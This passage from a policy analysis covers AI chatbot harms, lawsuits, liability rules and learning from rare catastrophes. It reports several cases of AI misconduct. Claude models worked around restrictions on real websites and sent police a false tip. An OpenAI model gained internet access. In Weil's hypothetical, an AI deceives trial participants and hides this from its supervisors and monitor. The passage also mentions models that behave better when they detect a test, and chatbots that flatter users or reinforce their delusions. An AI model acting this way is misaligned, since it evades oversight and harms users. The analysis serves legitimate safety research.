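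Officials have mostly asked companies for information. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. The FTC can demand such answers without accusing anyone of breaking the law. But the answers generally stay confidential unless the FTC publishes a report, so the public learned little from the inquiry beyond which companies the FTC was worried about.

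The research evidence is mixed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with about 1,600 people. Those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more.

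In a trial with 210 participants, Therabot, a chatbot that researchers built for therapy, reduced symptoms of depression much more than being on a waiting list did. Staff watched over the conversations, a safeguard that ordinary ChatGPT users don't have. In Denmark, Søren Dinesen Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, often by reinforcing delusions. Doctors don't routinely ask patients about chatbots, so the true number was probably higher.

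| Date | Source | What the public learned | Time since the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | La Libre | A Belgian man's suicide after using Chai | Date of death not published |
| October 2024 | Garcia's lawsuit | Sewell Setzer's death and conversations | 8 months |
| April to May 2025 | Users, then OpenAI | A sycophantic update had passed OpenAI's tests | 3 days until withdrawal began; a week until the full explanation |
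| August 2025 | Reuters | Meta's rules on conversations with children | Unknown |
| August 2025 | The Raines' lawsuit | Adam Raine's death and conversations | 4.5 months |
| September 2025 | The Peralta family's lawsuit | Juliana Peralta's death | 22 months |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | How many users show signs of suicidal planning | Almost 3 years after ChatGPT's launch |
| February 2026 | Wall Street Journal | OpenAI's decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter | 8 months after the ban |
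| September and November 2026 | Mother Jones | Some of the shooter's conversations | 7 to 9 months after the shooting |
| December 2026 | Federal court | Most of the shooter's conversations, due on 8 December | 10 months after the shooting |

Lawsuits revealed individual deaths, and journalists obtained the most damaging information about company decisions. Only OpenAI could report how common suicidal conversations were on its service, and no law required it to.

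### Would a test or a report have caught the harm?

When Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine died, no American law set pre-release rules for chatbots or required incident reports about them. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. California's SB 53 and SB 243 took effect in January 2026, but neither requires a company to report an individual suicide.

A test for sycophancy could probably have stopped the April 2025 update. Researchers had been publishing such tests for more than two years, and they are cheap to run. But officials would have had to include sycophancy in the list of required tests, and a legislator drafting a testing rule in 2023 would more likely have thought of bioweapons or racial bias.

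The conversations in the lawsuits would have been harder to anticipate. Researchers led by Ryan McBain at RAND, a research institute, put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 100 times each. None of the three directly answered any of the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous, so all of them would have passed a test limited to those questions. They were less consistent on questions of intermediate risk. But the researchers asked each question separately, not as part of a longer conversation.

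On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. A useful test would therefore have had to simulate weeks of conversation with a distressed teenager, including the model's memory of earlier conversations. This was possible in 2025, using a second AI model to play the teenager. It would have cost more than asking the model a list of questions, but not much for a company spending billions on computing.

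Mandatory reports might have helped most in the Tumbler Ridge case, since OpenAI knew about the account eight months before the shooting and its staff had already read the warning signs. Nobody had to prove anything in court first. Still, outsiders don't know how many users with similar conversations never hurt anyone. If there were thousands, the police would have had to find one dangerous person among a great many false alarms, and they would have visited many harmless people because of something they typed.

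Reports from users are also useful only if someone reads them. Paul Hebert, who sued OpenAI in May 2026, alleges that the company did not respond to four notifications about suicide that he sent in 2025, according to Tech Observer. If that is true, a law requiring companies to report what they know would need to be paired with one requiring them to read what people tell them.

### How many suicides to expect anyway

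ChatGPT might be causing many suicides, but the growing number of lawsuits is almost no evidence that it is.

The lawyers who asked to combine the California cases cited OpenAI's figures for August 2025, which were more than 700 million weekly users, 67.7 million of them in the United States. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT had no effect, and its users were otherwise typical, the expected number of suicides among its American users would be

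*67,700,000 × 14 / 100,000 ≈ 9,500 a year*

That is about 180 a week. At a worldwide suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year, there would be 63,000 suicides a year among all 700 million users. Many of these people would have used ChatGPT shortly before they died, and some would have discussed suicide with it, even if it had no effect on what they did.

If one in 500 of the bereaved American families found disturbing conversations and sued, there would be 19 suits a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on the suicide rate among its users. There would still be about 19 if it raised that rate by 2 percent, causing about 190 deaths a year, or lowered it by 2 percent, saving about 190 lives.

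The families of people whom the chatbot had pushed towards suicide would probably be more likely to sue than other families. If one in 20 of those 190 families sued, the total number of lawsuits would rise to about 29. But a few advertisements by law firms could produce the same increase even if the number of deaths stayed the same. Lawsuit counts also have a built-in bias, because nobody sues over a suicide that a chatbot helped to prevent.

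OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent has a similar weakness. Roughly one American adult in 20 has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. The estimate shows how often ChatGPT has a chance to help or harm them, but not which it did.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent rise in suicides caused by a chatbot, a study would need to follow about 12 million people in each of two groups for a year. OpenAI has enough users, but it would be unethical to assign anyone a version of its model that it believed to be dangerous, and matching users with death records would raise privacy problems. Smaller studies could measure suicidal thoughts or attempts instead, because these are far more common than deaths.

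Chat logs avoid part of this problem because they record what the chatbot said. If a chatbot helped a suicidal child hide his plans from his parents, a reader can see that it behaved badly without knowing the national suicide rate. A jury could find the design defective on that basis, but it would still have to decide whether the child would have lived if the chatbot had replied better. That depends on his history, the people around him and what he did after each conversation.

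Logs would be even more useful if researchers could replay them. They could take a real conversation up to the moment before a dangerous reply, run the same model from that point 1,000 times and count how often it produced something similar. Two similar replies would mean the original was a rare failure, while 600 would mean the company could have found the problem with very little testing. Engineers need to know this rate, and measuring it doesn't require estimating the model's effect on deaths.

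Researchers would need the model version the person used, with the same settings and memory. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. A court order to preserve old models may therefore matter as much as an order to preserve emails.

### Which changes followed which disclosures

Companies often changed their products within days or weeks of bad publicity, long before any judge ruled on the evidence. Character.AI announced new safety measures for minors, including a pop-up directing users to a suicide hotline, around the time Garcia sued. In December 2024, days after two Texas families sued, the company announced a separate model for teenagers.

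Character.AI made its biggest change in October 2025, when it decided to bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. By then it faced more lawsuits, the FTC's inquiry and a proposed federal ban. The company also mentioned news reports and questions from regulators, so the change shouldn't be credited to any one channel.

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update because users complained. It announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued and introduced them before the end of September 2025. After the Wall Street Journal's report on Tumbler Ridge, it told the Canadian government that it had changed its rules for contacting the police and would have reported the shooter's account under the new ones. It made this statement two months before the first Tumbler Ridge suit. Meta removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them.

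Some of these changes may have been under way already, since a company can't build parental controls in a week. Yet the timing suggests that a lawsuit's complaint did more to change chatbots than discovery has so far. In the GM case, discovery did more, because the company acted only after Lance Cooper had confronted its engineer with proof. A chatbot company can change its product quickly and cheaply, and the family's own evidence is frightening enough to make it act.

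Nobody outside the companies can say whether the changes worked. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls and retired GPT-4o. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers and helped him schedule social media posts to appear after he died. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* quotes the father as saying that the chatbot persuaded Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer. These are allegations, and one death can't show that the new safeguards failed in general, but the case does give OpenAI a specific conversation to test them against.

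### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes the company's chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Lawsuits were probably not the main cause. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which draws on 404 Media's reporting, the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million a month, and in 2024 it had spent $13.8 million a month on AI computing alone.

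Bankruptcy automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. Injured people must file claims with the bankruptcy court and usually wait behind secured lenders and the lawyers running the case. States can generally continue to enforce their safety laws, but they can't simply collect any money they win. A family that had turned down a settlement to present its evidence to a jury in late 2026 would now be in a poor position.

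Character.AI has little money to share among claimants. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to its intellectual property, and in early December Character.AI announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval. Together these sums would cover about six months of the company's recent losses. Insurance may pay some claims, and plaintiffs can still pursue Google or the founders unless the court extends the protection to them. But Character.AI is now close to the judgment-proof company in Shavell's model, so new suits against it are less likely.

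The evidence is also at risk. State attorneys general told the court on 14 October that any sale would have to address child safety and the privacy of users' conversations. In November, TechSpot reported that 42 of them had objected to selling the conversations. Character.AI says the buyer will get users' data, but not the accounts or data of under-18s.

That protects children's privacy, but those conversations are also the best record of how the chatbots treated children. Future plaintiffs and researchers can learn from them only if someone keeps them. The old models matter too, because the company had switched from building its own models to adapting other developers' open-weight models, and replaying a conversation on a new model would prove little about an old one. The court could order an independent custodian to hold sealed copies of both the conversations and the models, release a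 family's conversations to that family, and let approved researchers study the rest with names removed. If nobody pays for storage, the buyer and the bankrupt company will have little reason to keep the conversations or the models.

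## Why rare catastrophes are hard to learn from, and what can stand in for experience

Lawsuits, reports and tests have taught people most about harms that keep happening. Studying one wrecked Cobalt helped engineers understand a kind of switch that GM had put in millions of cars, and GM could then repair the rest. But if an AI system helped someone start a pandemic, or escaped its developer's control and did lasting damage, the danger might become obvious only when it was too late to prevent the harm. Anyone estimating such a risk beforehand has to work from a record that contains no catastrophes.

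### Why injury lawsuits come too late

A negligence claim requires an injury, so when a company takes a reckless risk and nobody is hurt, nobody can sue for negligence and demand the company's files. If the first injury is the catastrophe, there will be no earlier case to learn from. People who fear a future harm can ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop. But federal courts generally require proof that the harm is imminent, and outsiders can rarely prove that about a model they have never seen.

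After a catastrophe, even a rich developer may be unable to pay the damages it owes. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" liability unfair or bad for society.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The table adds what each choice would cost on average under strict liability.

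| Spending on safety | Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The company would choose the $10 million programme, because it can't lose more than the $5 billion it has. Society would be much better off with the $200 million one.

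Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law does better here, since a careful company may escape liability altogether. With these numbers it does only somewhat better. If courts treated the $50 million programme as reasonable care, the company would adopt it, because $50 million is less than $60 million. If they required the $200 million programme, the company would be better off spending $10 million and risking liability. Ramakrishnan accepts that insolvency remains a severe problem under either rule.

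Slow courts could even make things worse. A developer that has already caused more harm than it can pay for has little left to lose. Ramakrishnan warns that such a developer might rush into something riskier while awaiting judgment, hoping to earn enough to survive.

### What a clean record can prove

Developers have released many models, and none has caused a catastrophe. A statistical rule called the rule of three shows how far that record should reassure us.

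Suppose each release carries the same independent chance *p* of catastrophe. The chance of *n* releases in a row without one is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. To find the highest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5 percent:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

After *n* trials without a catastrophe, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk per trial is about 3 divided by *n*. After 300 releases without a catastrophe, the risk could still be as high as 1 percent per release. At that rate, the next 300 releases would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one catastrophe. Bringing the limit down to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 clean releases.

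The true risk may be far below the limit, or even zero. But the calculation is also too generous in one respect, because it treats every release as the same experiment. A weak chatbot from 2022 could not have helped anyone make a weapon, so its harmless record says almost nothing about a model released in 2026. If only the ten latest models are comparable, the limit is about 26 percent. (The shortcut gives 30 percent, because it slightly overstates the answer when *n* is small.)

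Counting conversations instead of releases doesn't help. A billion conversations without a catastrophe would lower the upper limit on the risk to 3 in a billion per conversation, but a service that handles a billion conversations a day could still cause three catastrophes a day.

### Making companies pay for catastrophes that did not happen

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, accepts that courts can't make anyone pay for the worst catastrophes and proposes charging companies earlier. If an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the people harmed would collect punitive damages based on the risk of that catastrophe. Someone is hurt in these cases, which Weil calls near misses or warning shots, so a lawsuit is possible.

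Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants, and hides this from its human supervisors and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. The jury decides that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

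The general formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. A plaintiff's punitive damages are

*S = N × (Cₚ / Cₜ) × (Eₚ / Eₐ)*

Here *N* is the expected harm too large for anyone to pay for, $2 billion in the example. *Cₚ* is the plaintiff's own injury, and *Cₜ* is all the payable harm the company's conduct could have been expected to cause. The last fraction adjusts for how closely this kind of injury is tied to the catastrophe. *Eₚ* is 1 if precautions that halve the injuries also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 percent. *Eₐ* is the average of this figure across all the payable harms.

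*Cₜ* is an expected amount, so it depends on how likely the injuries were. In the clinical trial, *Cₜ* is $10 million if the system was certain to injure those 100 people. If there was only a 10 percent chance that it would, *Cₜ* is $1 million, and the total punitive damages have to be $20 billion to make the company take the full risk into account beforehand. If the chance was 1 percent, they have to be $200 billion. Few developers could pay that, which brings back the problem the proposal was supposed to solve. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, concedes that the mechanism fails if warning shots are unlikely, but on these figures it starts to fail even when they are only uncommon.

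The smaller harm must also share a cause with the large one. A shared cause is plausible in Weil's example, since a system that deceives its overseers to recruit patients might later deceive them for a worse purpose. It is less plausible for biological weapons. An amateur who asks a model for help and fails usually hurts nobody, so there is no victim to bring a lawsuit. People may well sue over a chatbot's bad medical advice, but preventing bad advice would do little to stop someone from making a weapon.

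A company might also prevent the small harms that warn of a larger risk without reducing the larger risk itself. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that liability could encourage this, and relies on the last fraction in the formula to discourage it. That fraction helps as long as some small harms remain. But a company that eliminated all of them would pay no punitive damages, however dangerous its system still was, and outsiders would lose their best evidence of the danger.

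Such a lawsuit could teach people a lot if it went ahead. The plaintiffs would have to prove *N*, which no ordinary injury case requires. Weil suggests that experts list the ways the system could have caused a catastrophe, then test whether it was capable of each one and how likely it was to try. Discovery would give the experts the developer's own tests to start from.

The jury would still have to estimate a probability from this evidence. If it chose 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil argues that a jury is better placed than a regulator because it will have seen how the system failed. But Weil also wants the experts to ignore the failure when they estimate the probabilities, because the company could not have known about it when it deployed the system. Jurors may find it hard to ignore the failure that led to the lawsuit.

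Existing law is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, but Weil wants them for ordinary carelessness too, or even where a company was not careless. State judges or legislatures could make that change. But the award in the example is 200 times the compensatory damages, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. A state law might not overcome that limit.

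### Objections to relying on liability

Weil's plan influences companies through what they expect to pay, so it works badly on those that are too optimistic. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare the problem to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to be the one who has overestimated the prize's value. Similarly, the companies most eager to release models may be those that most underestimate the danger.

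Weil would require liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, so that a more cautious insurer has to agree before a release. A talk that Harvard College (2026) advertised for February combined this requirement with strict liability and punitive damages. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that insurers usually insist on a cap and may find it impossible to set a price for a catastrophe with no precedent. An insurer would also want to examine the model first, so the requirement would work much like a pre-release rule, with an insurance company in place of the official.

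In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball doubts that liability does much about extreme risks, even when companies know of them. Ball writes that managers tend to put such enormous costs out of their minds, and that nobody has good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk. One long-term solution might be a shared insurance scheme like the one for American nuclear plants, which limits each operator's liability. Weil objects that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe but nobody knows how to do that for very capable AI, so capping liability would relieve developers of the risk they most need to worry about.

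In the earlier plan for private governance, Ball accepts that a developer should be liable if its model escapes a test and starts defrauding people. But Ball objects to making developers pay when customers misuse a model, comparing this to suing a telephone company over a fraud committed by phone. Ball and Weil are therefore closest on loss of control, where Weil's smaller harms are also most likely to share a cause with the catastrophe. Their largest disagreement is over misuse, where Weil's proposal looks weaker anyway.

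Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, model a related problem, in which AI products can cause ordinary accidents and also carry an extreme risk too large for full liability to be practical. In their model, making companies pay for more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can improve welfare, much as Weil hopes. It can lead companies to choose the right degree of autonomy for their products and the right amount of research if that research reduces both kinds of risk together, but not if a company could direct research at the extreme risk alone.

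As an invented example, suppose ordinary accidents would cost a company $40 million in damages, and the extreme risk has an expected cost of $100 million that the company would never pay. A $10 million programme to make the product more reliable would halve both. The company will fund it because it saves $20 million in damages. A second $10 million programme would halve only the remaining extreme risk, saving society $25 million and the company nothing. Raising the damages for ordinary accidents gives the company more reason to fund the first programme but not the second. In the *Economic Journal* version of their paper, Chen and Hua conclude that regulations limiting the extreme risk can do better than liability in this situation.

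In the model by Figueroa and colleagues, fines have a similar weakness because they don't help when an investigation proves nothing. The alternative is to ban a product without proof of harm. Figueroa and colleagues acknowledge that such bans can block useful products, and mention the artificial sweetener cyclamate, which the United States banned although other countries found little evidence of harm.

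*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that competition creates another problem. In its model of two racing developers, a catastrophe would hurt each developer equally whichever one caused it, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether a developer prefers to go first or let its rival go first. The paper proposes that developers put up a deposit and forfeit it if they deploy a system without independent safety certification, whether or not anything goes wrong. No one has to wait for a smaller accident as a warning, and the certifier has to examine the system before anyone uses it. But how well this works depends on how good the certifier's tests are.

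### How nuclear regulators learn from near misses

Nuclear regulators have faced the same shortage of experience for decades. They want to know how often a reactor's core will overheat and suffer serious damage, but this has hardly ever happened. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has therefore studied "accident sequence precursors", events that could have been the first steps towards core damage.

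Nuclear plants have to report many kinds of equipment failure and shutdown, even when nobody is hurt. Analysts enter each serious report into a model of that plant. The model lists the pumps, valves, power supplies and operators' actions that keep the core cool, and how often each one fails. Analysts mark the equipment that actually failed as broken and calculate the chance that everything else would have failed too. If that chance is at least one in a million, the event counts as a precursor.

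In 2002, for example, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Because nobody was injured, there was no injury claim. The commission's analysts estimated that the plant's condition over the previous year had about a 6 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, which made it one of the most serious precursors on record.

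To estimate the overall risk, analysts multiply how often each kind of event happens by its chance of leading to core damage, then add up the results:

*expected accidents per year = sum of (events per year × chance that each leads to an accident)*

This lets them learn from hundreds of events instead of waiting for a disaster, but the answer depends heavily on the second number. Minarick and Kukielka published the first large study in 1982, estimating that American reactors in the 1970s had about 2 to 4 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. An industry group replied that this was roughly 30 times too high.

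American reactors have since run for around 4,500 reactor-years without core damage, whereas at the 1982 rate we would expect 9 to 18 accidents. This doesn't prove the estimate was wrong for the 1970s, because operators made many improvements after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. It also doesn't confirm the industry's figure of close to 1 in 10,000, which by the rule of three would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage.

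### The same calculation for AI

Suppose that AI developers report 20 serious near misses a year, such as a model getting out of a test environment, and analysts judge that each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of turning into a catastrophe. Multiplying the two gives a risk of about 1 percent a year. That would be alarming, and nobody could have estimated it from a record of zero catastrophes.

The table shows what happens if the analysts have misjudged the chance by a factor of ten in either direction.

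| True chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 in 200 | 10% | 63% |

A government might reasonably ignore the first row and halt AI development because of the last row. Learning from experience which row is right would take a very long time. After a year with 20 near misses and no catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe per event could still be as high as 14 percent. Confirming that it is below 1 in 2,000 would take about 6,000 near misses without a catastrophe, or 300 years at this rate.

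Missing reports usually distort the estimate less than a bad guess about the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe. If companies conceal half of their near misses, the estimate is too low by a factor of two, while a wrong guess can easily change it tenfold. The exception is when companies conceal the worst events. Suppose that 19 of the 20 near misses each had a 1 in 20,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe and the other had a 1 in 100 chance. The total is about 1.1 percent a year, but an authority that never heard about the most dangerous event would calculate 0.1 percent.

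Nuclear analysts can estimate the chance that an incident will lead to a serious accident fairly well because engineers have tested the same kinds of pumps and valves thousands of times. Nobody has comparable records for the safeguards around an AI model. Those safeguards may also fail together. Suppose a model has got past one restriction and three more stand between it and serious harm, each of which fails one time in ten. The chance that all three fail is one in 1,000 if they fail independently, but one in ten if a model that can deceive one of them can deceive them all. Reactors have shared weaknesses too, such as a flood that disables several pumps at once, but an AI model might also actively look for ways around its remaining safeguards.

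Unlike nuclear engineers, AI developers can repeat a near miss safely. They could copy the model into a sealed simulation of the same situation, run it thousands of times and count how often it goes further than the first time. A thousand runs without escalation would put the upper limit on the escalation rate at 3 in 1,000, which is still six times the 1 in 2,000 in the example. Six thousand such runs would lower the limit to 1 in 2,000, and a large company could afford them. The results would understate the risk if the model detected the simulation and behaved better there.

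### Which AI near misses have become public

Companies themselves have disclosed most of the known near misses, as they did after the break-in at Hugging Face. Two later disclosures concern events that outsiders might never have discovered.

Anthropic (October 2026), in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one July case, a small Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip through a website about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. Fortune (October 2026), in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the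 false tip "unacceptable".

OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Stopping such expensive work for 11 days suggests that the company took the event seriously, although nobody appears to have been harmed.

No injury lawsuit revealed any of these events, or could easily have done so. California's SB 53 would probably not have required companies to report most of them either, since it generally covers only incidents involving a death, an injury or deception that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The public learned of them within days or a few months because two companies chose to publish them. If a company has announced no near misses, it may have had none or may not have looked for them.

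These accounts still lack much of the information a nuclear analyst would need. They describe the actual impact as "minimal" but don't include an estimate of what could have happened, like the one for Davis-Besse. To make such an estimate for Claude, an analyst would need to know how many tasks it had attempted, how often it got around a restriction, which safeguards were still in place and what a more capable model with the same tendency could have done. The authority that receives incident reports could ask every developer for this information in a standard form.

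Both companies responded by restricting internet access. Anthropic suspended live access for all its internal evaluations, and OpenAI now runs its frontier training without it. That makes another accident less likely, but also makes the tests less like real use. As a partial substitute, OpenAI now has its strongest models continually test its containment. If it published how many attempts they made and how many succeeded, outsiders could regularly learn from near misses that put nobody in danger.

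Companies may stop volunteering information if disclosure becomes expensive. Under Weil's proposal, a company's account of a near miss could become evidence for billions of dollars in punitive damages the next time someone got hurt. Ramakrishnan suggests making companies pay for staying silent too. A developer that lost an injury case would owe extra damages if it had failed to look for the harm and disclose it, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for not having hired them. Directors would have reason to fear this liability even if the company were certain to go bankrupt.

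### What tests can show before release

Ramakrishnan wrote in 2024 that direct regulation of AI might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't emerged. By 2026, Ramakrishnan thought these capabilities were emerging and that independent experts or officials needed legal power to check whether developers were investigating the risks properly. Tests are the obvious way to do this because they don't require an injury or a near miss.

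*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports one of the best experiments so far. It tested whether AI models could help beginners with laboratory work of a kind that might be misused. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or ordinary internet access alone. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

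Random assignment and a comparison group gave the researchers the base rate that chatbot lawsuits lack. The laboratory setting also matters, because a model can do very well on written biology questions and still fail to teach someone to handle cells.

The lack of a significant difference is only limited reassurance, because only about nine people in the whole trial finished the core tasks. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so AI could have nearly doubled the success rate without producing a significant difference. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling.

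The AI group also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though again chance could explain the differences. Partial success is useful, as nuclear precursors are, because it is much more common than complete success, so a moderate-sized trial can detect a change in it. If people with AI got further in each later trial, officials would have a warning before anyone finished.

Such trials date quickly. This one tested models from mid-2025, which were already old when the results came out in February 2026. By September, Anthropic was treating its newer Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's lower risk threshold for biology, which concerns help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns help with novel weapons of these types. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator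 Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) agreed with that judgment but doubted that such tests would detect a step change in advance.

The doubt is reasonable. If capabilities grow steadily, a developer can test often and stop while a model is still well below the danger level. For example, if models become twice as helpful to a would-be attacker between one test and the next, a developer that stops at half the dangerous level will be safe. But if one new training method makes a model eight times as helpful, the model can go from a quarter of the dangerous level to twice the dangerous level without first triggering the rule to stop. Testing a model several times during training makes this less likely, as does releasing it in a form that the company can withdraw, although Gans's argument for learning from use depends on people surviving the first harm.

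Researchers could measure how often tests miss a sudden change. They could take a harmless skill that is about as hard to learn as a dangerous one, secretly give some models extra training in it, and ask the usual evaluators to identify the models that had improved sharply. The evaluators should also receive models with no extra training, so that they couldn't succeed by saying every model had improved. Even if they caught all of the first 20 sudden improvements, they might still miss up to 14 percent of such improvements in the long run, so the exercise would have to run many times before anyone relied on it.
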